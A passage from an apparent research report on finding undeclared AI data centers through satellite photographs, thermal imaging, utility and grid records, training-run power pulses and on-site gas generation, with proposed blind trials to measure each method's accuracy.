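In nearly all of these cases, someone had mentioned the site before an analyst looked at it, which made the search much easier. Madison County, Mississippi, covers about 1,900 square kilometers, so the newspaper's tip cut the search area to about one five-thousandth of the United States. From the tip, the analysts also knew the company, and so what type of building to expect. The Ohio discoveries were closer to unprompted, but the analysts were already examining a business park where Meta was building a data center.

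An inspector looking for an undeclared cluster in a large country would have neither advantage. At $15 per square kilometer, high-resolution images of all of China would cost more than $140 million for a single pass, and somebody would then have to examine them. Intelligence agencies have their own satellites and don't pay by the kilometer, but they would have to search the same area. A sensible search would start with free Sentinel-2 images to find new clearings and large roofs, then use purchased high-resolution images to check the candidates. Most candidates would be housing, warehouses and factories. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, this approach is doubtful because even very large data centers may look too generic to identify from scratch. The study also describes automated detection as mostly conceptual, though the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer has tried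 an image classifier on the problem.

The two-stage search would also miss clusters installed in existing buildings. According to data republished by Globaia, xAI has a cluster of 11,000 H100s and about 1,450 older chips in part of a shared data center in Atlanta, using around 17 MW. *Business Insider* made the cluster public in February 2025, when it reported on documents submitted to a county development authority. Images from August 2025 and July 2026 show no significant change to the building. A satellite analyst could easily tell that it was a data center, but would have had no reason to single it out from others like it.

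In places with many data centers, the main problem is telling which ones hold AI chips. The Horinger New Area in Inner Mongolia alone has 62 computing centers, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Cooling equipment helps somewhat. On Huawei's campus there, Epoch AI's analysts judged that only two of the three zones had enough cooling for AI. But dense cooling doesn't prove that a building holds AI chips, and this test would miss Amazon's AI buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

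A blind trial would measure how well analysts can find AI data centers from images alone, which these case studies can't. For each of several large regions, the organizers would get a complete list of data centers from utilities and operators, including those that have never been in the news. The analysts would receive images and a fixed budget, but no news reports, permits or company names. Some regions should contain no AI data centers, so that analysts can't assume there is one to find. Since anyone who works on the subject has probably studied Epoch AI's maps, the organizers would need unfamiliar places or analysts new to the subject.

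A test of how well analysts find AI data centers in satellite photographs would have to score finding a data center separately from recognizing that it holds AI chips. It should report the true positive rate for each size of site, the number of false alarms, and the effort needed to rule each one out. For the sites that analysts find, the organizers could compare the estimated power with meter readings.

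The trial would need to be fairly large. If analysts found all of 20 hidden sites, the result would still be consistent with a true positive rate as low as 86 percent, because a method with that rate finds 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty. To rule out rates below 95 percent with the same confidence, they would have to find 59 sites without a miss, more than half as many as Epoch AI has listed worldwide. A government could start with its own territory, where it can demand the records and inspect every building the analysts flag.

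## What heat shows

Ordinary photographs rarely show whether a finished data center is running. Epoch AI's probable overcount at Abilene is an example. Thermal images are better for this, because a working data center always releases heat.

### From infrared light to temperature

Every surface emits infrared light, and a warmer surface emits more:

emitted power per square meter = emissivity × 5.67 × 10^-8 × T^4

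T is the temperature in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273. Emissivity is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well a material radiates. Concrete, paint and vegetation are above 0.9, while bare metal can be below 0.3.

The atmosphere absorbs much of this light, so satellite sensors use two bands that pass fairly well through clear air, mid-wave (about 3 to 5 micrometers) and long-wave (about 8 to 14 micrometers). Surfaces at everyday temperatures emit far more in the long-wave band. A telescope of a given size takes sharper images in the mid-wave band, but by day those images include reflected sunlight.

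To turn brightness into temperature, analysts correct for the atmosphere, estimate the surface's emissivity and calculate the temperature from those values. If they overestimate the emissivity, a hot metal duct can look cool. *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating heat in cities, treats temperatures from Landsat, the American satellite program whose data is free, as accurate to about 3 °C. *Land-cover change and urban heat in a warming climate* gives a typical error of 1 °C under clear skies. Comparisons between neighboring surfaces in one image are more reliable than absolute temperatures.

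A thermal sensor measures the temperature of whatever surface faces the sky. It can't detect heat inside the computer rooms, and it barely detects the hot air above the fans, because air that lets infrared light through also emits little of it. The warm spots are mostly fan blades, coils and metal housings that the exhaust has heated.

### Why brightness doesn't give power

A 10 MW data center that releases its heat from a roof of 2,000 square meters gives off 5,000 watts per square meter, about five times the strength of direct sunlight at noon. If the roof is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings, the formula above gives only about 60 watts per square meter of extra infrared, or roughly 1 percent of the total. Nearly all the rest of the heat leaves in warm or moist air.

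The visible fraction varies a great deal, so the missing 99 percent can't be reliably estimated from it. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that the university's researchers measured exhaust 8 to 14 °C warmer than the surrounding air from air-cooled equipment at data centers around Phoenix. When the exhaust is 10 °C warmer, removing 10 MW of heat takes about 800 cubic meters of air a second. Doubling the airflow halves the warming, so the equipment looks cooler although the computers are drawing as much power as before. A cooling tower can remove the same 10 MW by evaporating about four liters of water a second, and on a hot, dry day it may look no warmer than its surroundings.

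Pixel size is a second problem, because the sensor averages everything inside a pixel and a small warm roof blends into the cooler ground around it. The table shows how this affects the 2,000-square-meter roof in images from three sources: SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images; Landsat; and MODIS, a NASA instrument that maps the whole planet.

| Source | Pixel width | Pixels covered by the roof | Apparent warming if the roof is 10 °C warmer |
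|---|---|---|---|
| SatVu | 3.5 m | about 160 | 10 °C |
| Landsat | 100 m | 0.2 | 2 °C |
| MODIS | 500 m | 0.008 | 0.08 °C |

Landsat thermal images usually come with 30-meter pixels, but *Thermal amplification by large-footprint buildings in cold-climate cities* explains that these are 100-meter data resampled to match the satellite's other bands. Resampling adds no detail, so a 10 MW site would at best make one Landsat pixel about 2 °C warmer. That is within the range of error and much less than the difference between a dark roof and a lawn on a sunny day.

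Night images avoid much of the confusion from sunlight. An ordinary warehouse cools after sunset, while a data center keeps releasing heat at nearly the same rate. A row of warm chillers at 3 a.m. is good evidence that a building is in use, and if only half the rows are warm, some halls are probably idle. Counting the warm units is a better way to estimate power than measuring their brightness, but it can still mislead because operators often save energy by running every fan slowly rather than a few at full speed.

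### The Rockdale image

In December 2025 SatVu (2025) published a thermal image with 3.5-meter pixels of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company said that distinct heat signatures from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active or dormant.

Transformers may be the most useful of these. They turn a small part of the electricity passing through them into heat, and that part grows with the load, so a warm transformer means somebody is drawing power, whatever cooling the computers use.

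SatVu sells this kind of image, and it released no meter readings to check its interpretation against. It also described the image as near-real-time, but the image was probably about two years old when SatVu published it. ESA's *About HotSat-1* lists the company's first satellite as operational only from June to December 2023, and the second did not reach orbit until 2026. The image shows that the method can pick out equipment at a large site, but not that anyone was monitoring Rockdale at the time.

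The choice of site also shows a basic limit of thermal imaging, since 50 MW of bitcoin mining and 50 MW of AI training would look alike if they used the same cooling equipment.

SatVu is now better placed to provide current images. Its HotSat-2 satellite launched on March 30, 2026, according to *Satellite*, a World Meteorological Organization catalog entry. It crosses the equator at noon on one side of its orbit and at about midnight on the other, and the midnight pass is useful for viewing a data center without sunlight. According to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), the satellite photographed activity at a Cuban refinery on April 25, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. Heat revealed the activity before the announcement in this case, but a refinery has furnaces far hotter than any chiller.

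SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reports that a third satellite has since returned its first images. Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* describes plans for ten satellites that could revisit a site up to 20 times a day. A competitor, Hydrosat (2026), has announced Osiris, a constellation that would combine high-resolution thermal images with daily coverage of wide areas. Faleti's *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (2026) reports that the company is also developing Nyktòs, a program for governments that want their own thermal surveillance.

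For now, sharp thermal images are better for checking a known site than for finding a new one, because each image covers a small area. One SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometers, according to the company's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026). Covering Madison County, Mississippi, would take about 120 scenes, and covering China would take about 600,000.

### Do data centers warm the land around them?

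If data centers warmed the land for kilometers around, they would be much easier to find, because free, coarse images would be enough. Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026) reported such warming in *The data heat island effect*. They used MODIS surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024 on a 500-meter grid and a list of more than 11,000 data centers, keeping only the 8,472 outside dense urban areas. Removing outliers and problem data left 6,733 data points.

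Researchers compared the land temperature at each site around the time its data center opened with the average over the preceding five years, after adjusting for the seasons. The land was 2.07 °C warmer on average, with increases at individual sites ranging from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. They found warming of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away and some effect out to 10 km.

The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group of other new buildings. Masley, a writer who often disputes claims about AI's environmental harms, argues that the satellites were mostly measuring roofs and parking lots that had replaced grass. On a sunny day, such surfaces can be 20 °C warmer than grass, or more. A 500-meter pixel covers 250,000 square meters, so 25,000 square meters of new roof and pavement would raise its average temperature by 2 °C, even with no servers running.

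Masley also checked whether waste heat could explain the warming farther out. If a 100 MW data center spread all its heat over the ground within 1.6 km, each square meter would receive about 12.5 watts. Keeping the ground 1.5 °C warmer would take at least 15 watts per square meter, because a warmer surface loses heat faster. But most of the exhaust rises and blows away. If 2 to 5 percent of the heat reached the ground, it would warm the ground by 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

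The sites were also much smaller than 100 MW, according to *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators. Most were around 10 to 20 MW and predated the AI boom, Judge notes.

The temperature in the study jumps when the data centers open, whereas construction should warm a site gradually as builders clear land and add pavement. Masley calls this a mystery and suspects that the recorded opening dates are unreliable. Waste heat doesn't explain the jump well either, because operators usually fill a new building with servers over months or years.

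Ground measurements support the critics on how far the heat reaches. The Arizona State researchers drove cars with temperature sensors upwind and downwind of four sites of 36 to 169 MW between June and October 2025. The air downwind was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and at most about 2 °C warmer, and they could detect the difference up to about 500 meters from the perimeter. They measured air temperature, while the satellites measured surface temperature, but exhaust that had already dispersed could hardly warm a surface kilometers away.

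A smaller study, by the journalism project Amenaza Roboto and published by the Pulitzer Center, did include comparison buildings. It used Landsat data to compare a 12 MW data center in Pando, Uruguay, with a nearby postal depot and textile warehouse, before the data center opened in 2016 (2000 to 2013) and after (2017 to 2025). The data center's land had become 2.1 °C warmer than its surroundings. About 0.2 °C of this was a background trend. The statistical model attributed 83 percent of the rest to the loss of vegetation and the new building and pavement, and the remaining 0.32 °C to running the computers and their cooling.

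That figure is low partly because one of the four server rooms was empty and Landsat passes over in the morning, when the sun is already warming every roof. The researchers also found that the land within 150 meters of the data center was about as warm as the building itself, while around the warehouses the temperature fell with distance. They calculated a less than one-in-a-billion chance that the 0.32 °C was a coincidence. This is too confident, because the study covered only one data center and two other buildings, and something peculiar to the site, such as a new road, could produce a similar pattern.

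Even if the estimate is right, producing it took 32,861 temperature readings over 25 years at a site whose location and opening date were already known. An inspector looking for an undeclared 12 MW cluster would have to detect a difference of a third of a degree in images whose temperature readings are often wrong by a degree or more.

### Clouds, seasons and warm neighbors

Thermal infrared light doesn't pass through thick cloud, so the sensor records the cloud top instead, which is usually colder than the ground. SatVu's infrared images therefore can't provide the oversight "regardless of weather" that its advertising promises. *HeatCast* (2026), a dataset of surface temperatures in 124 American cities, uses the least cloudy Landsat scene for each month and tries up to twenty alternatives before recording a month as missing. Analysts who want several clear nights in a row may wait a long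 time in a rainy region.

A Landsat satellite returns to the same place only every 16 days. Each pass records a single moment, so a factory running a night shift looks as busy as a data center. Analysts need images from many nights, including weekends and holidays, to show that a load is constant.

Cold, clear nights give the best contrast in thermal images, but the warm spots can move as the weather changes. In cool weather, the Pando data center in Uruguay uses large rotating wheels to cool its indoor air with outside air, so the chillers do less of the cooling. An analyst who saw cold chillers in July, which is winter there, could wrongly conclude that the servers were off.

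Many other buildings are warm at night. Steel mills, cement kilns, glassworks and refineries are often much hotter than data centers, and SatVu hopes to monitor some of them in the same way, according to *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026). Food plants and cold stores may be harder to rule out, because they have similar cooling units on their roofs. A data center inside an industrial zone can be hard to distinguish from its neighbors, and gas turbines next to the halls may appear brighter than the cooling equipment in thermal images. A thermal sensor detects even less if the owner sends the heat into a river or underground rock.

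### Comparing images with electricity meters

No published test shows how closely anyone can estimate a data center's power from a thermal image. Such a test would need hourly meter readings from perhaps 50 sites between 1 and 200 MW, with a mix of air-cooled chillers, dry coolers and evaporative towers. A satellite would photograph each site on many nights over a year, while instruments on the ground recorded wind, humidity and air temperature. The researchers would fit a model to half the sites and use it to predict the power of the other half without seeing their meter readings.

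Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment are a natural standard for judging thermal images, and it expects them to be mostly within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If thermal images are less accurate, they are mainly useful for showing whether halls are on or off. They could still improve the cooling-equipment estimates by showing how much of the equipment is running. This might resolve cases like Google's Omaha campus, where the cooling towers seem too large for the chips.

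Changes at a single site should be easier to measure than differences between sites, because the roof, the fans and the emissivity stay the same. An operator could raise and lower the load in steps of 10 percent while a satellite or an aircraft took images, to find the smallest step that researchers can detect. The images should also include unlabeled cold stores, bakeries and other buildings that are busy at night, so that the researchers learn how often they mistake one for a data center.

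## What electricity records and grid connections show

Thermal images give at best a rough estimate of how much power a data center draws. The electricity supplier has the exact figure, and its records on the site usually begin years before the first server arrives.

### The file on a large load

The first record is a connection request, in which a developer tells the utility where the site is, how many megawatts it needs and by when. Engineers at the utility or the regional grid operator then do a system study, simulating the grid with the new load to find which lines and transformers they would have to reinforce. If the developer goes ahead, it and the utility sign a contract that sets the price and the maximum load. The utility builds or extends a substation, where a meter records consumption, typically every 15 minutes or every hour.

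Many requests for grid connections never turn into actual demand, because developers often ask for more power than they will use or approach several utilities about one project. The US Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) reports that ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, had 41,000 MW of requests for new cryptocurrency mines and had approved planning studies for 9,000 MW of them. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special tariffs for large customers and other measures to weed out speculative projects. Where these measures work, the remaining requests will be a better guide to which facilities will be built.

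System studies now contain more detail about the customer because data centers have begun to disrupt the grid. When the voltage dips, their protective equipment may switch the computers to batteries and then to generators, which suddenly leaves the grid with too much power. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that data centers drawing about 3,800 MW in Virginia did this on July 22, 2026, after a fault on a single line. Grid operators therefore want customers to submit simulation models of their electrical equipment. Southern Company, a utility group in the American Southeast, requires models of each large site as planned, as built and as finally adjusted. An inspector with such a file could tell a data center from a smelter without visiting. But the file may name only the company that owns the building, not the tenant that owns the chips.

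Outsiders in the United States can read parts of this file:

| Document | Who can see it in the United States |
|---|---|
| Connection request | Usually confidential, though grid operators publish totals |
| System study | Mostly confidential, though some planning papers give the county and expected load without the customer's name |
| Substation and power line | Often public, because state or local authorities must approve them |
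| Contract | Often confidential, or public with the price or customer's name blacked out |
| Metered consumption | Confidential for each customer, though EIA publishes totals for each utility |

The federal government is trying to learn more. In March 2026 the EIA began pilot studies of 196 companies that run data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). Participation was voluntary, and each company had to report on only one data center. In April the agency told senators that it planned a mandatory survey, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). On November 27 the EIA proposed an annual survey of every data center of 1 MW or more, with about 1,400 respondents (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026). The survey would include data centers much smaller than those analysts can reliably recognize from orbit. But it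 would rely on operators' own reports, and the owner of an undeclared cluster would not submit one.

Utility records would provide a check on the operators. On December 1 Congress passed an act requiring EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, which utilities already file, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Federal regulators have also approved a register of loads of 50 MW or more in PJM, the grid that covers much of the eastern United States. A customer who appears in utility records but not in the survey would then stand out, as long as the utility knew the customer was running computers.

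Outsiders have much less electricity data for China. Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, deliver nearly all the electricity. The National Energy Administration publishes monthly totals for the country and for broad sectors, but not for individual customers. Some provinces post their energy reviews of large projects, which may include expected consumption. Most public information about individual sites comes from companies and local governments that want investors to notice them, as with VNET's signing ceremony in Ulanqab. In the Gulf, the state controls most utilities, and sites usually become known when a developer such as Khazna announces them.

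### Steady by the hour, pulsing by the second

An office district uses far less electricity at night than by day, but a data center full of AI chips uses nearly the same amount around the clock because the chips are too expensive to leave idle. The data center's hourly load stays high and rises slightly on hot afternoons, when the cooling works harder.

A training site's power draw rises and falls within each minute because tens of thousands of chips switch between computing and communicating at the same time. In each training step, every chip first computes on its own share of the data, which takes a lot of power. Then all the chips exchange results, which takes much less, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a 2025 paper by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. An H100's power drops by about 80 percent within milliseconds when it stops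 computing to communicate, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for training racks.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the power swing of a cluster of 100,000 H100s at about 67 MW. An H100 draws 700 watts when computing and about 100 when waiting. Power supplies lose a tenth of the power they take in, so the 600-watt difference becomes 667 watts at the grid, or about 67 MW when all 100,000 chips pause together. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would swing by 6.7 MW. Swings are smaller when the chips are split among several jobs. The measurements the paper cites show swings that recur anywhere from once a second to once every few tens of seconds.

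Inference doesn't create the regular pulses in power draw that training does, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), because the chips are not all working on one problem. A regular pulse would therefore mean that the chips are probably training a model, which photographs and thermal images can't show.

### Who can detect the pulse

The best evidence comes from the utility Dominion Energy, which serves most of Virginia's data centers. Its transmission lines have synchrophasors, which record voltage and current many times a second with precise time stamps. According to Cheerla, Dominion's engineers noticed power swings after outages and took them for a sign that the grid was unstable. A year of synchrophasor data showed that data centers were raising and lowering their load about once every 2.5 seconds.

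An ordinary meter would miss power swings that repeat every 2.5 seconds. Each 15-minute reading averages 360 of them, so the utility's billing records show a flat line. A synchrophasor that takes 30 readings a second can follow oscillations only up to 15 a second, and Dominion has observed one at 14.7 a second. That episode lasted about two hours, and the site's owner traced it to the input stage of its battery systems. Any customer with similar systems might cause such an oscillation, whatever its computers were doing.

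It is less clear how far away the pulse can be detected. Voltage changes are strongest near the site, and NVIDIA notes that other customers on the grid can experience them as spikes or sags. They normally fade with distance, except during resonance, when the pulse matches a frequency at which a region's generators naturally oscillate against one another. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, simulated this on simplified models of two North American grids and found that AI loads could amplify oscillations between distant areas. Real-world data on such fluctuations are scarce, as *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also notes. None of the 19 field observations in Cheerla's catalog measures how far a training pulse carries.

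Anyone can measure the frequency of a grid's current from a wall socket, and it is nearly the same across a connected grid, but a single cluster barely changes it. When Virginia's data centers cut their demand by 3,800 MW in July 2026, the frequency reached 60.092 cycles a second instead of the usual 60. If the effect were proportional, a 6.7 MW swing would move the frequency by less than 0.0002 cycles a second, while normal drift is a hundred times larger.

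The pulse is also disappearing as operators remove it to protect their equipment. In Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), an executive whose company is developing equipment to manage these fluctuations says that demand can spike to 50 percent above a site's design capacity for a split second. One remedy is to keep the chips busy with pointless calculations while they wait for data. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that such software completely removed the training pulses from a very large cluster. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program that the company has used on real training jobs, and NVIDIA has built smoothing into its GB200 racks.

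Some utilities now require sites to smooth their power draw. Southern Company allows swings of no more than 10 MW when they repeat between 0.1 and 5 times a second. By the arithmetic in *Pre-Dispatch*, the main component of an unsmoothed pulse would break that limit at around 40,000 H100s. Large training clusters, whose pulse would otherwise be the easiest to detect, are therefore the most likely to have none. An inspector also can't treat a smooth load as suspicious, because the utility may require it.

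### How EIA found 137 bitcoin mines

The EIA's study of cryptocurrency mining shows how much a government can learn from records alone. Mines are warehouses or containers full of specialized computers that run day and night, and by early 2024 officials were worried about their effect on the grid. The agency already collected data from utilities and nearly every American power plant, but it had no direct way to identify miners among millions of customers.

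Its analysts found 137 mines by searching the internet and reading trade publications, company financial reports, news articles and the answers that mining companies had sent to members of Congress. The frequently cited total of 10,275 MW covers only the 101 mines whose maximum power they could establish, an average of about 100 MW each. They knew both the location and the capacity of only 52 mines.

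The agency's electricity data helped mainly after a news story or company report had identified a location. At five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, generation rose sharply from 2021, when cryptocurrency miners moved in, and the plants used more of their output on site. An analyst could search for such jumps without a tip, but a plant may generate more for many other reasons.

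The analysts checked their list against an outside estimate. At 80 percent of maximum power, the 101 sites would use about 70 terawatt-hours (TWh; a billion kilowatt-hours) a year. The outside estimate, based on the worldwide bitcoin network and the American share of it, was 25 to 91 TWh. The list fits that range, but the range is so wide that dozens of large mines could be missing.

EIA then obtained emergency approval for a mandatory monthly survey of the miners, and two mining companies sued, claiming that it was rushed and invasive. The agency halted the survey, Kearney of Reuters reported. Federal law lets the agency demand such information from any company that uses a lot of energy, according to Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington*, so the obstacle was procedure, not a lack of authority. These miners weren't even hiding from the government,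 and many had told investors about their sites.

### The 403 data centers of a Harvard study

Two and a half years later, researchers led from Harvard did something similar for the largest data centers. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Sustainability* in November, examines how much electricity these buildings use and which power plants supply it. Dominici (2026) recalls in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* that the first obstacle was the lack of any authoritative public list of the data centers.

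The researchers obtained a list of 675 sites from a commercial data provider and checked them against satellite images and OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. They kept the 403 sites whose floor area they could establish. The provider had power capacities for all but six of these, and the researchers estimated those six with a statistical model based on floor area, climate and region. The average capacity was 39.9 MW.

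The researchers estimated annual consumption by multiplying capacity by the hours in a year and by an assumed average load. They tried four loads between 48 and 70 percent of capacity, which gave totals from 68 to 99 TWh, with a central figure of 82 TWh. None of these figures came from a meter. The highest total is nearly 50 percent above the lowest entirely because of the assumed load, which utilities could quickly replace with measured data.

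The study has other gaps that matter for detection. It leaves out 272 of the 675 sites, and the researchers estimate that the rest account for 56 to 82 percent of such data centers' electricity use. It can't separate AI from other computing, and it may miss power that sites generate for themselves. Most importantly, it began with a directory, so it can't show how many sites the directory's provider had missed. Even the federal estimate of national data center consumption, in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), starts from shipments of computing equipment rather than meter readings.

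### Other steady loads

A utility that listed its largest round-the-clock customers would find many that have nothing to do with AI. The table gives rough, typical patterns.

| Load | Usual size | Over a day | Within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training cluster | 10 MW to over 1,000 MW | Flat | Regular pulses unless smoothed |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Up to 500 MW | Flat, with cuts when prices are high | Steady |
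| Aluminum smelter | Hundreds of MW | Flat | Mostly steady |
| Chip factory | Tens of MW to over 100 MW | Flat | Steady |
| Paper mill | Tens of MW | Flat between maintenance stops | Mostly steady |
| Electric steel mill | Tens of MW to over 100 MW | Varies with each batch | Large, irregular swings |
| Hospital campus | Up to about 10 MW | Higher by day | Steady |

*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centers and the grid, cites a Texas reliability official who compared AI data centers to steel mills because of their "very fast, very large ramps". A good recording of power demand should distinguish the two, because an arc furnace's demand fluctuates irregularly as the scrap melts, while a training job's demand follows a repeating pattern. Cryptocurrency miners often shut down when electricity is expensive, whereas the owner of a training cluster has more to lose by stopping. A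 chip factory is harder to rule out because its demand is steady, it has a lot of cooling equipment and it needs reliable power.

A site's use can also change while its grid connection stays the same. In Rockdale, Texas, where SatVu photographed a bitcoin mine, two mines that can each draw up to 500 MW stand on the grounds of a former aluminum smelter. An analyst abroad who saw the same power lines before and after would have no reason to suspect that computers had replaced the furnaces.

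### Reading a grid without its owner's help

A cooperating utility makes the search fairly easy. Its staff can list every customer above 10 MW, cross off the factories and hospitals they know, and put fast recorders on the rest. Grid faults also help reveal data centers, which usually stay off the grid for at least 20 to 30 minutes after switching to their own generators because the generators have a minimum running time. However, Cheerla notes that a pause in computing and a switch to backup power can look identical in the record at the connection point.

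Much like EIA and the Harvard team, researchers with only public filings can find owners who appear in public records and don't mind being found. If a state keeps its filings secret, researchers can use satellite images instead. These show power lines, substations and transformers, which indicate the most power a site could draw. They don't show how much it actually draws, though warm transformers give a hint. Night-light images are even less useful, because their pixels are hundreds of meters wide and a data center needs no more outdoor lighting than a warehouse.

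National electricity statistics are also too coarse to reveal a hidden data center. Economists have used electricity figures to question China's reported economic growth, and Wasil and colleagues suggest using the same approach to find hidden data centers. But China uses more than 10,000 TWh a year, and a 100 MW site running continuously uses less than 0.9 TWh, about one part in 11,000. No outside model of the Chinese economy is accurate enough to detect a difference that small.

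The remaining option is espionage, and Wasil and colleagues mention stolen grid data and secretly placed measuring devices. A copy of State Grid's customer records would probably be more useful than years of satellite images, because the company keeps records for most of China. The records would still omit any site with its own power supply, and a government that expected theft could list a cluster as something else, such as a paper mill. Outsiders can't know whether an intelligence service has such records.

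The usefulness of measuring devices is easier to test openly. The operator of a training cluster in a friendly country could switch its smoothing software on and off at agreed times while engineers recorded the voltage at the substation and at points 1, 10 and 100 km away. If the pulse faded within a few kilometers, an intelligence service would need a device near every suspect site. If it was still detectable at 100 km, a few recorders in ordinary buildings could cover a province, at least for clusters whose owners had not smoothed the load.

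A broader exercise could use the same country's grid as a stand-in for a hostile country's. One team would get satellite images, national statistics and recordings from a few wall sockets, and would have to list every load above 10 MW and identify its type. The organizers would check the list against the utilities' customer records. They could then repeat the exercise after giving the team a partial, outdated copy of those records, to measure how much stealing such records would help.

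## Power made on site as a way around the grid

A growing number of AI data centers generate their own power, at least for their first few years, so an inspector who searches electricity records can't assume that a cluster buys its power from a utility.

### Why operators build power plants

Developers generate power on site mainly because it is faster than waiting for a grid connection. American utilities and grid operators take more than 55 months to process a request to connect a load above 200 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, estimate that a power plant for a site with 1,000 MW of IT power costs about $5 billion, which a company selling access to AI models could earn back in 20 days. At those prices, getting an inefficient generator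 this year is worth more than waiting until 2030 for a good one.

Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, counted 59 American data centers with plans for their own generation, totaling about 90,000 MW. Only about 2,000 MW was operating in mid-2026, and xAI owned 1,498 MW of it. About 60 percent of the total existed only as announcements or early plans. BloombergNEF's worldwide count was similar, with 2,000 MW of on-site gas power operating and 114,000 MW planned, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Almost 90 percent of those projects were in the United States. Thomas expects about 3,000 MW in the United States by the end of 2026, as do Holbrook and colleagues.

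Federal policy encourages the trend. In March 2026 seven companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their data centers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the regional power markets, ordered grid operators to justify or reform their pricing for very large customers, as the American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection* explains. An infrastructure law enacted in early December, known as BAAJA, requires data centers to pay for grid upgrades, which gives operators who must pay another reason to avoid the grid. Johnson (2026) reports in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* that the Senate has already voted to exempt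 some data centers and that the House will probably vote on December 8.

### Behind the meter and off the grid

Behind-the-meter power comes from generators on the customer's side of the utility's meter, and the site may still have a grid connection. Off-grid power supplies a site with no grid connection. The industry often uses the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters to an inspector because a behind-the-meter site usually leaves connection records and an off-grid site doesn't.

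Connection records can still mislead. Holbrook and colleagues describe a data center that draws 1,000 MW, has 1,200 MW of its own generators and may import at most 250 MW from the grid. Judging by its connection file, the site would appear to be a quarter of its real size. Another arrangement lets a site export surplus power but not import any, so the grid operator would list it as a power plant, and someone searching for large customers would miss it. But both sites remain electrically connected to the grid, so swings in power draw from a training run could still reach the utility's instruments.

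Many operators use their own generators only until a grid connection arrives, as xAI did at Colossus 1, its first Memphis data center. Others are staying off the grid at a very large scale. Epoch AI wrote in its article on decentralized training that it knew of no plan for more than 1,000 MW of off-grid power at one AI data center. But by September 2026, OpenAI was about to start up an off-grid campus in Texas with 1,400 MW of IT power and more than 500 gas engines.

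Congress may make such sites harder to trace. The *Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January, would exempt off-grid power suppliers from regulation by FERC and the Department of Energy. A supplier would lose the exemption if it connected to any grid, even for backup. House Republicans proposed a companion bill in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Power Rule Exemptions for Data Center Makers Proposed in House* (2026). The EIA is part of the Department of Energy, so the bill might also exempt these suppliers from the EIA's power plant surveys. It would not cover air permits, which environmental regulators issue.

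An off-grid cluster doesn't request power from a utility, so the utility has no record of it for an inspector to find. But every way of generating electricity on site leaves its own traces.

### What 100 MW leaves behind

A gas turbine with an efficiency of 40 percent has to burn 250 MW worth of gas to produce 100 MW of electricity. A cubic meter of natural gas contains about 37.5 megajoules, so the turbine needs 24,000 cubic meters an hour:

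250 MJ per second × 3,600 seconds ÷ 37.5 MJ per cubic meter = 24,000 cubic meters

Holbrook and colleagues report that a planned Texas campus has contracted for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough for about 750 MW of engines. That is about 23,600 cubic meters an hour for each 100 MW, nearly the same as the previous figure.

Trucks can deliver compressed gas as a stopgap, but a large trailer holds roughly 10,000 cubic meters, so a 100 MW site would need 58 deliveries a day, or one every 25 minutes. Any permanent site needs a pipeline. At high pressure, a buried pipe about 15 centimeters wide would be enough. The strip of bare soil above it usually shows in free satellite images for a season or more, until grass covers it. The gas company's records last longer, since it has a contract and a meter for the site, as an electric utility would. National gas statistics are little help to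 outsiders because a 100 MW site would use about 210 million cubic meters a year, roughly 0.05% of China's consumption.

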